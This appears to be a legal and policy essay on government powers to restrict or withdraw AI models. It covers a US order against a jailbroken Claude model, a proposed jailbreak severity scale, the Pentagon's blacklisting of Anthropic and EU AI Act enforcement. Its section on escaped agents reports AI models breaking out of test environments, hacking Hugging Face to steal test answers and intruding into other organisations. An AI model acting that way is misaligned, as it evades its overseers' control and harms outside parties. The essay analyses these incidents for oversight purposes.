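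Maldonado argues that the remedy was much broader than the risk required. The government could have described the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for repairing the safeguards and escalated only if the repair failed. It could also have asked Anthropic to restrict only the behaviour that worried officials. The return of Mythos to a vetted list shows that narrower arrangements were possible.

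At 1 p.m. officials had asked Anthropic to take both models down altogether. The export rules do not let officials order a withdrawal, and the nationality rule seems to have been less the aim than the closest legal way to get one. This counts against the defense that Lutnick restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic's weak records turned the restriction into a worldwide shutdown.

America's allies lost access along with everyone else. Some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, President Trump had signed a memorandum directing that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The Commerce Department then made a company cut off friendly governments in roughly this way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential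 candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The damage to trust may well outlast the order, because a foreign hospital choosing a model now has to consider whether Washington might switch it off.

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had warned for months that the model's underlying abilities were too dangerous for general release. If a jailbreak had exposed them, criminals could have copied the technique within hours. A hearing lasting several weeks would have come too late, and Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on if the alarm proved false. Officials also say they first asked Anthropic to cooperate. One told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

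The need for speed is a reasonable defence of a stop lasting a few days, but it doesn't explain why the order ran until the end of June. Anthropic's engineers had been going through the report with officials since the first weekend, and the department never had to show that the danger remained. Nor does the need for speed explain why officials could not describe the threat on the telephone. Amazon had already told Anthropic what it had found, and sharing evidence need not delay an order by more than a few hours.

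Some people suspected the order was motivated by a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Outsiders cannot determine who is right, which is a good argument for requiring written reasons for such orders.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's answer to the lack of a standard is a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In a draft from July, Anthropic proposes four criteria:

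1. **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? A technique that speeds up the work of an expert scores high.
2. **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work on? One that exposes a single flaw scores zero.
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** Once someone knows the technique, how much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
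4. **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker learn the technique? One already posted online gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work gets none.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, for example because nobody can fix the flaw soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0.

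Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used across the internet that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but today it would be level 0 because every security scanner detects it. If Anthropic's tests on the Amazon report are right, that jailbreak probably belongs at or near level 0, and an agreed scale might have ended the dispute on the first afternoon.

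The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar test on the day of the partial clearance. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also has four criteria, including whether a jailbreak works for only one reply or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. The bigger difference is who applies the criteria. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to its severity. Responses would range from a patch, through identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would use the scale to decide how fast to respond. The CNAS arrangement seems better for a government that wants to overrule a developer, because it can't rely on the developer's own score.

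Scoring a jailbreak against the tools already available can understate the danger. If several companies release models that will help someone break into a bank, a jailbreak that makes one more model do so scores zero, even though the danger to banks has grown. The comparison is fair to the company, because stopping its model alone would achieve little, but officials who used only this scale might never find grounds to act.

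Neither proposal sets the level at which a government may order a withdrawal, or how sure the government must be of the score. A workable rule might let the Commerce Department suspend a model at level 4 based on a preliminary test by CAISI, and at level 3 only after the developer had seen the results and replied. At lower levels, the department could ask for a repair. A jailbreak scale also wouldn't cover other kinds of danger, such as the suspected access to Mythos by a group linked to China.

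## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic loosen its limits

Three and a half months before the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic loosen its restrictions and let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and officials banned the company from government work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the officials acted lawfully.

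### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts in detail, and most of them are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its rules allowed more than the public version's, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

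These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it had no technical way to enforce them. The department seemed untroubled by them at first. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had never addressed. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another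 supplier.

### The deadline and the ban

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's demand. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

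Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

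Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed it the next day. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What a supply chain risk is

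Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry would let enemies tamper with military equipment before delivery. Under that law, a supplier is a supply chain risk if an "adversary" might use its products to sabotage a national security system, maliciously build unwanted functions into it or otherwise "subvert" it. The secretary can exclude such a supplier from contracts for those systems, but must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not let the secretary bar a supplier from working with other agencies or make contractors stop using it for unrelated work.

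The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader than the older law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it covers "any person", while the older law requires an adversary, and that its list of threats ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Hegseth invoked an urgent national security interest, which let him act at once.

*Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic* (Gold and Cole, 2026) reports that the label had previously applied only to companies that officials linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic is American and had told the department exactly what its limits were, which a saboteur would have hidden. Many outsiders therefore thought Hegseth was misusing the laws. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former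 judges, former service secretaries and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

### The department's argument

The department mainly argues that a private supplier should not add its own list of forbidden missions, because the president answers to voters and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department. Michael argued that a supplier's policy preference "baked into the model" could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons or body armour.

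The department also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, which an officer facing incoming drones would not have time to do. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. The public version of Claude had also once refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix.

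This is a good argument for buying from another company. The military does not have to accept a contract clause it dislikes, and Amodei's objection to surveillance was partly a view about what the law should be, which is for Congress to decide. His objection to autonomous weapons was a claim about the limits of his own product, like a tyre maker's warning that its tyres are unsafe above a certain speed. Accepting that limit would still leave the military to choose its own operations. But neither the principle nor the practical worries explain why Hegseth needed to stop a company that makes boots for the military from using Claude.

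### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws send challenges to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. At both sides' request, the appeal court paused the appeal to wait for a ruling in Washington. Lin made her decision final on 27 August.

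Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk had risen.

She also held that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first, because a reply would have exposed a basic mistake. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it.

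Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might plant something in a future model, and that models are too opaque for the department to check. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which left only their distrust of Anthropic. Lin ruled that this distrust did not fall under the 2010 law, and found no sign that Hegseth had considered any less intrusive measure. She did not order the department to buy from Anthropic.

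### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the judges seemed likely to rule against the Pentagon at the hearing in May. On 25 September, however, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

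Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, not why. It reasoned that because Anthropic already trains Claude not to do certain things, the department could reasonably fear that it would add more refusals. It also accepted Lin's view that the older law requires hostility. The majority held that the department could make a clean break instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, and that a hearing after the decision was enough because the matter was urgent.

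The majority disagreed with Lin on free speech. The department had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, so the majority concluded that the contract dispute had caused the break.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. The law would then not cover an honest supplier that openly enforces its terms. Her reading seems better because, as National Law Review observes, the majority's reading could make a software company a supply chain risk for being able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

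The two courts' findings on speech conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was judging much more than the removal of Claude from military systems. The department probably would have dropped Claude over the contract term alone, but that term doesn't explain why the federal housing finance regulator also stopped using Claude, or why every military contractor was supposed to cut ties with Anthropic.

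Both rulings stand for now, so the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in the department's work, but the wider bans that Lin struck down are not in force. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and by early December the court had not answered it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

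Congress may settle the point first. A defence bill under discussion in July would stop the department from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026).

### The June memorandum

While the cases were running, President Trump made the department's position a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on. They must also ensure that no company materially modifies such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

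Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires them. Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, and the exceptions as a way for the National Security Agency to keep using Mythos. The memorandum gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

Part of this is sensible, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a targeting system during a battle. A military can prevent that by running its own copy of the model. According to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met this requirement, since Anthropic could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The rule against preventing use is less clear. It might cover only a remote off switch, or it might also cover contract terms like Anthropic's two limits, or refusals trained into the model.

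The memorandum also changes who can stop a faulty system. If a developer discovers that a model it sold to the army misreads a certain kind of radar image, it can warn the army and offer a new version, but it cannot withdraw the old one. That is acceptable only if the army has people who can judge the warning. The memorandum does require testing, and it calls for systems that operators can monitor and take corrective action on.

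### How the demand differs from a safety order

Both sides said they were preventing harm. The department worried that software might refuse a soldier's instruction, while Anthropic worried about surveillance of Americans and machines killing people by mistake. The stated purpose therefore doesn't distinguish this demand from a safety order. The change the government wanted is a better guide, because a safety order limits what a system does to outsiders, or stops it, whereas the department wanted Claude to be allowed to do more.

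Officials may sometimes be right to want fewer limits. A health agency, for example, could reasonably object to a chatbot that won't discuss overdoses with a nurse. But weak evidence can justify a halt only because a halt can usually be reversed, and the effects of removing a limit may be irreversible. Nobody can undo a mistaken killing, and people under secret surveillance may never know to complain.

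Another difference is that a company can obey almost any safety order by withdrawing its product, whereas Anthropic offered to withdraw and the government punished it for that. The department's demand was ordinary bargaining as long as Anthropic could lose the contract and continue its other business. It became compulsion when Hegseth threatened to force the company to supply Claude, and again when he told contractors to stop dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

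Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could. Much would depend on what he ordered. A lawyer could delete two clauses from a contract in a few minutes, but removing a refusal from the model would require engineers to train it to do something they consider unsafe.

Anthropic got independent review, which nobody obtained for the Commerce Department's order against Fable. Judges saw the memo, the emails and sworn statements from both sides. Still, the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force for more than six months before the court ruled on it. The finding of retaliation relied heavily on officials' open displays of anger. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance. A more careful official with the same motive would have left Lin much less evidence.

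### Limits for an override power

Any law that lets officials change an AI system could also let them remove its safeguards. If a statute lets an agency order a developer to "modify" a dangerous model without limiting the kind of change, an official could call the model's refusal of a request a defect and order the developer to remove it. The statute should therefore allow only changes that reduce the danger named in the order. Any power to remove safeguards should be in a separate law that requires a judge's approval first. The delay would rarely matter, since the government can usually buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

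The law should also count withdrawing the system as compliance, and limit any penalty to the system and the use that create the danger. That limit would have ruled out the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but would still let an agency stop using a product it distrusts.

The agency that buys a system should not decide whether its supplier is a threat. Hegseth was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in the negotiations and the official who decided whether it was a threat. A separate testing body such as the Commerce Department's CAISI could at least have told him that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. CAISI's staff also work for the president, so their review would protect a supplier better against mistakes than against a grudge.

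Written reasons help only if officials have to produce them before they act. The 2010 law already required a written finding, but Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed one. A stricter rule would keep an order from taking effect until the agency had sent the developer its evidence, with an exception of perhaps 72 hours for real emergencies. Under that rule, Michael would have had to describe the supposed back door to Anthropic, which knew there wasn't one.

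Legislators should also expect courts to read vague words broadly when officials invoke national security, as the D.C. Circuit did with "manipulate". A definition limited to hidden or hostile interference would protect a company that states its limits openly. It would also make a supplier with secret loyalties harder to exclude if officials could not prove those loyalties, but they could still decline to buy from it.

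## The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act lets authorities restrict, withdraw or recall AI products. The US Congress had not passed a law for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so the officials who moved against Anthropic relied on export controls and procurement law. Under the AI Act, national authorities deal with most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, deals with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and sit inside products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Marcelin (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, calls this division a "hybrid enforcement model".

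In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. If a firm sells diagnostic software to hospitals, a withdrawal stops more hospitals from buying it, and a recall makes the firm switch off the copies already in use.

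Both definitions cover only AI systems. The Act also lets the Commission have a model withdrawn or recalled, but does not define those terms for models. The omission hardly matters for a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model might mean anything from deleting the official download to trying to track down the copies people already have.

### How a national authority removes a system

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the national procedure begins when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under EU product law, the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended or foreseeable use. The authority then checks the system against the Act. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days.

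Suppose a Spanish firm sells interview software that infers applicants' emotions from video. The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, apart from medical and safety uses. If the firm ignored the Spanish authority, the authority would have to provisionally ban or restrict the software in Spain and notify the Commission and the other 26 countries. They would have 30 days to object, rather than the three months allowed for breaches of most other rules. If nobody objected, the Spanish measure would be considered justified, and authorities elsewhere would have to restrict the software too. If another country objected, the Commission would decide under Article 81 whether the measure could stand.

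A Spanish ban could therefore spread across Europe without anyone outside Spain examining it. The process is quick, but a lack of objections from 26 busy agencies is weak evidence that the Spanish agency was right. The firm's main protection is that it can challenge the ban in the Spanish courts.

Article 80 covers companies that wrongly declare their products to be outside the "high-risk" category, which includes software used in hiring, schools and policing. The authority can reassess the product and make the company follow the stricter rules.

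A high-risk system can follow every rule and still hurt people. Article 82 of the AI Act lets the authority act in such cases without finding a breach. After consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, it can require the company to remove the danger by a deadline. This test is close to one based on harm alone, which seems right for dangers that legislators did not foresee. A company that followed the rules may not deserve punishment, but that is no reason to leave a harmful product in use.

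National authorities probably can't use Article 82 yet. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Until those rules apply, authorities can act mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

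The Omnibus may also have moved the best-known chatbots from national supervision to the Commission's AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a version still under negotiation, which gave the Office sole supervision of systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### The Commission's route, step by step

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not delay them. The AI Office, which exercises these powers within the Commission, can act against any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

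The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. If officials suspect that a developer has failed to do this, they can take these steps:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer informally, in what it calls a technical compliance dialogue.
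2. Under Article 91, it requests documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do this if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk.
4. It may hold a more formal "structured dialogue" with the developer, either before asking for access to the model or before requesting any changes. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
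5. Under Article 93, the Commission requests measures, which can go as far as withdrawal or recall.
6. Under Article 101, it fines a developer that has broken the rules or refused a request.

A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office an alert if a majority of its members agree, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

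The evaluation in step 3 is unusually thorough. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to a model's source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the procedure, adds the weights and the servers that run the model, and lets officials ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, including which prompts they tried. If the Commission hires outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past year. These powers could remove much of a developer's advantage in knowledge if the testers know what to look for.

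*Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". The first brings the developer into line with its duties. The second reduces a risk, and the Commission can request it only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the EU. The third restricts, withdraws or recalls the model, and has no further condition.

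On a literal reading of the law, the Commission would need stronger evidence to ask for a better filter than to ask for the whole model to come off the market. The EU's courts would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate to its aim. But nobody can say in advance what proof a withdrawal would need. The "unacceptable risk" test that the US Commerce Department applied to Fable had the same problem.

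### Whether a developer can refuse a request

A Commission request under Article 93 is in practice a compulsory order, although "request" usually suggests that the other side may refuse. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act require developers to supply what the Commission asks for, but Article 93 has no equivalent sentence. The Future of Life Institute finds the duty to comply in Article 53, which requires developers to cooperate with the Commission, and Article 101, which lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to carry out a measure it has requested.

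The penalty might still be too small to make a company withdraw a model. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If that company made $3 billion a year in profit from its European customers, it would be better off paying the fine once and keeping the model on sale.

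The Commission could presumably open a second case if the company carried on, but Article 101 does not specify how often it may do so. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but sets no rate. Under the proposed American *AI Kill Switch Act*, fines at the maximum daily rate would total $1.2 billion after 60 days.

The Commission also gave itself a faster tool in the July regulation. Before it opens formal proceedings, it may order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. This resembles the test for an English emergency protection order, but the regulation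 sets no time limit.

A developer could challenge this power in court. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act, one about how to run evaluations and the other about the procedure for fines. Neither mentions orders to take a model off the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't create such a power in a regulation about procedure. The Commission could reply that the rules must provide for urgent cases and that the Act already lets it have models withdrawn. The developer's argument seems fairly strong, because an emergency power this broad would normally be in the Act itself, which elected legislators voted on.

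### Hearings, files and courts

The most detailed protections apply to fines. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. The developer can then see every document cited in the findings, except other companies' secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the Commission's file, apart from internal papers, if they promise not to show it to their client. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever officials take a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years.

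The rules on withdrawal give developers less protection. Under Article 93, the AI Office "may" start a structured dialogue first but does not have to. Article 94 does, however, give developers of general-purpose models the same rights as makers of other products under EU law. The Commission must therefore state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Fable order included none of these guarantees.

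The Commission investigates the developer, decides the case and sets the penalty. A developer that objects to the decision has to bring a case itself, normally within two months, before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. In the United States, car regulators have to defend a recall order in court if the manufacturer refuses it. Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision, though the judges can suspend it if the developer shows that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.

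The EU's judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one. If a developer challenged a withdrawal, they would check whether the Commission had followed the law, and they usually defer to it on complicated technical questions. The developer might first have to prove that it can sue, since EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. A request to withdraw a model should qualify if refusing it can lead to a fine. If the courts disagreed, the developer would have to refuse the request and risk a fine before any judge considered whether the withdrawal was justified.

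### The escaped agents of summer 2026

The first real test of these powers came within weeks of their taking effect. In the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking, The Next Web reports.

Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* traces the break-ins to Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic and had mistakenly left a supposedly simulated environment connected to the real internet. Claude got in with simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

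Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express. On 26 August, MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the panel of further incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, and said agents had attacked European, Australian and American targets, according to Punto Informatico.

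The AI Office also sent requests specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Virkkunen said the Office's requests to developers also covered outside testing of models and whether models run in environments they cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

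On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission was still at the second of its six steps, partly because the companies had cooperated and officials did not need to compel them to provide the basic facts.

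Opening proceedings might limit what the Commission can do in an emergency. The July regulation provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings" but has no provision for them afterwards. If an agent escaped again in February, OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that the Commission, having opened proceedings, could no longer order interim measures, its quickest power.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

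One of the Act's research exemptions, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. That hardly describes OpenAI or Anthropic, which build models to sell. Two others are more useful to them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still at that stage.

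A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, according to Punto Informatico, but that the Act would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers object that the Act covers only models already on the market.

The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument. Under the Act, a company makes a model available on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face, whose systems the agents broke into. Article 2(8) does keep "testing in real-world conditions" within the Act, but the definition of that phrase covers planned trials that gather data on how a system performs in its intended use, not escapes.

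The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing those models, as well as from selling and using them. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among those risks. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in Europe, so the Commission could argue that a badly sealed test environment shows a failure to manage the risks of development. Bloomberg's sources described the possible breach similarly, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

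The companies could answer that Article 55 covers only the development of models that have since gone on sale. If they are right, the Commission's case would depend heavily on when each escaped model reached the European market. The exemption for work before release would not cover a model already on sale when it escaped. The case would be much weaker for a model that OpenAI never released.

If a court accepted the companies' reading, the Act would have a large gap. Developers test their most capable models before adding all the safeguards in the version customers use, so a model may be most dangerous before it goes on sale. But legislators chose to exempt that stage, partly so that researchers could experiment without first satisfying a regulator. If they now think that was a mistake, they should amend the Act.

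Withdrawal would be a poor remedy for these incidents. The danger came from how the companies ran their tests, and withdrawing Claude from the EU market would not make a test environment in California more secure. The agents could also have attacked a Belgian company whether or not the model was on sale in Belgium. Binding commitments would work better. For example, OpenAI could promise to physically disconnect its test machines from the internet, let an outside firm try to break out of them, and report any escape to the AI Office within a day. If OpenAI broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case and fine the company.

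### Using the power against an American company

A US developer could fairly easily withdraw a model from the EU market. It would have to block customers by location, as OpenAI did in Italy, not by nationality. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, whom the Commission can contact. But Article 93 covers only what the Commission can ask of developers. If a developer refused to switch off its European service, the Commission would need another law to make internet providers block it or cloud companies stop hosting it.

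A developer could also leave Europe to escape the AI Office. That would achieve what the Commission wanted if it had asked for a withdrawal, but if it had asked only for a safety improvement, Europeans would lose the service and everyone else would go on using the unimproved model. The size of the European market makes leaving unlikely, but a company could delay releasing its newest model there, which would cost it less.

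Much of the harm from a withdrawal would fall on Europe. Its companies lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington, and many would be just as unhappy to lose a model because of a decision in Brussels. Anthropic has also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, which helps find software flaws. The agency advises the Commission on these models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

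The US government would probably retaliate against a ban on OpenAI's main product, or at least threaten to. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings could raise tensions further. A ban would annoy him more than a fine. The Commission is supposed to ignore the US reaction when it judges whether a model is dangerous, but the commissioners also negotiate trade with Washington and would probably not ignore it entirely.

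The AI Office is small for its task. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission added 38 people in July. Christoph cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Outside experts can help, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the Office can't easily use those who already work for the developers.

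Officials also prefer to talk first. The AI Office calls technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice can expect more trust and fewer demands for information than those that do not. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta had not when Christoph wrote.

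Before the Commission's powers began in August, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the cybersecurity agency about the dangers of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission's spokesperson replied that once it had those powers, it would make sure it got access to the model if it needed it. A developer that refuses that kind of request now risks a fine.

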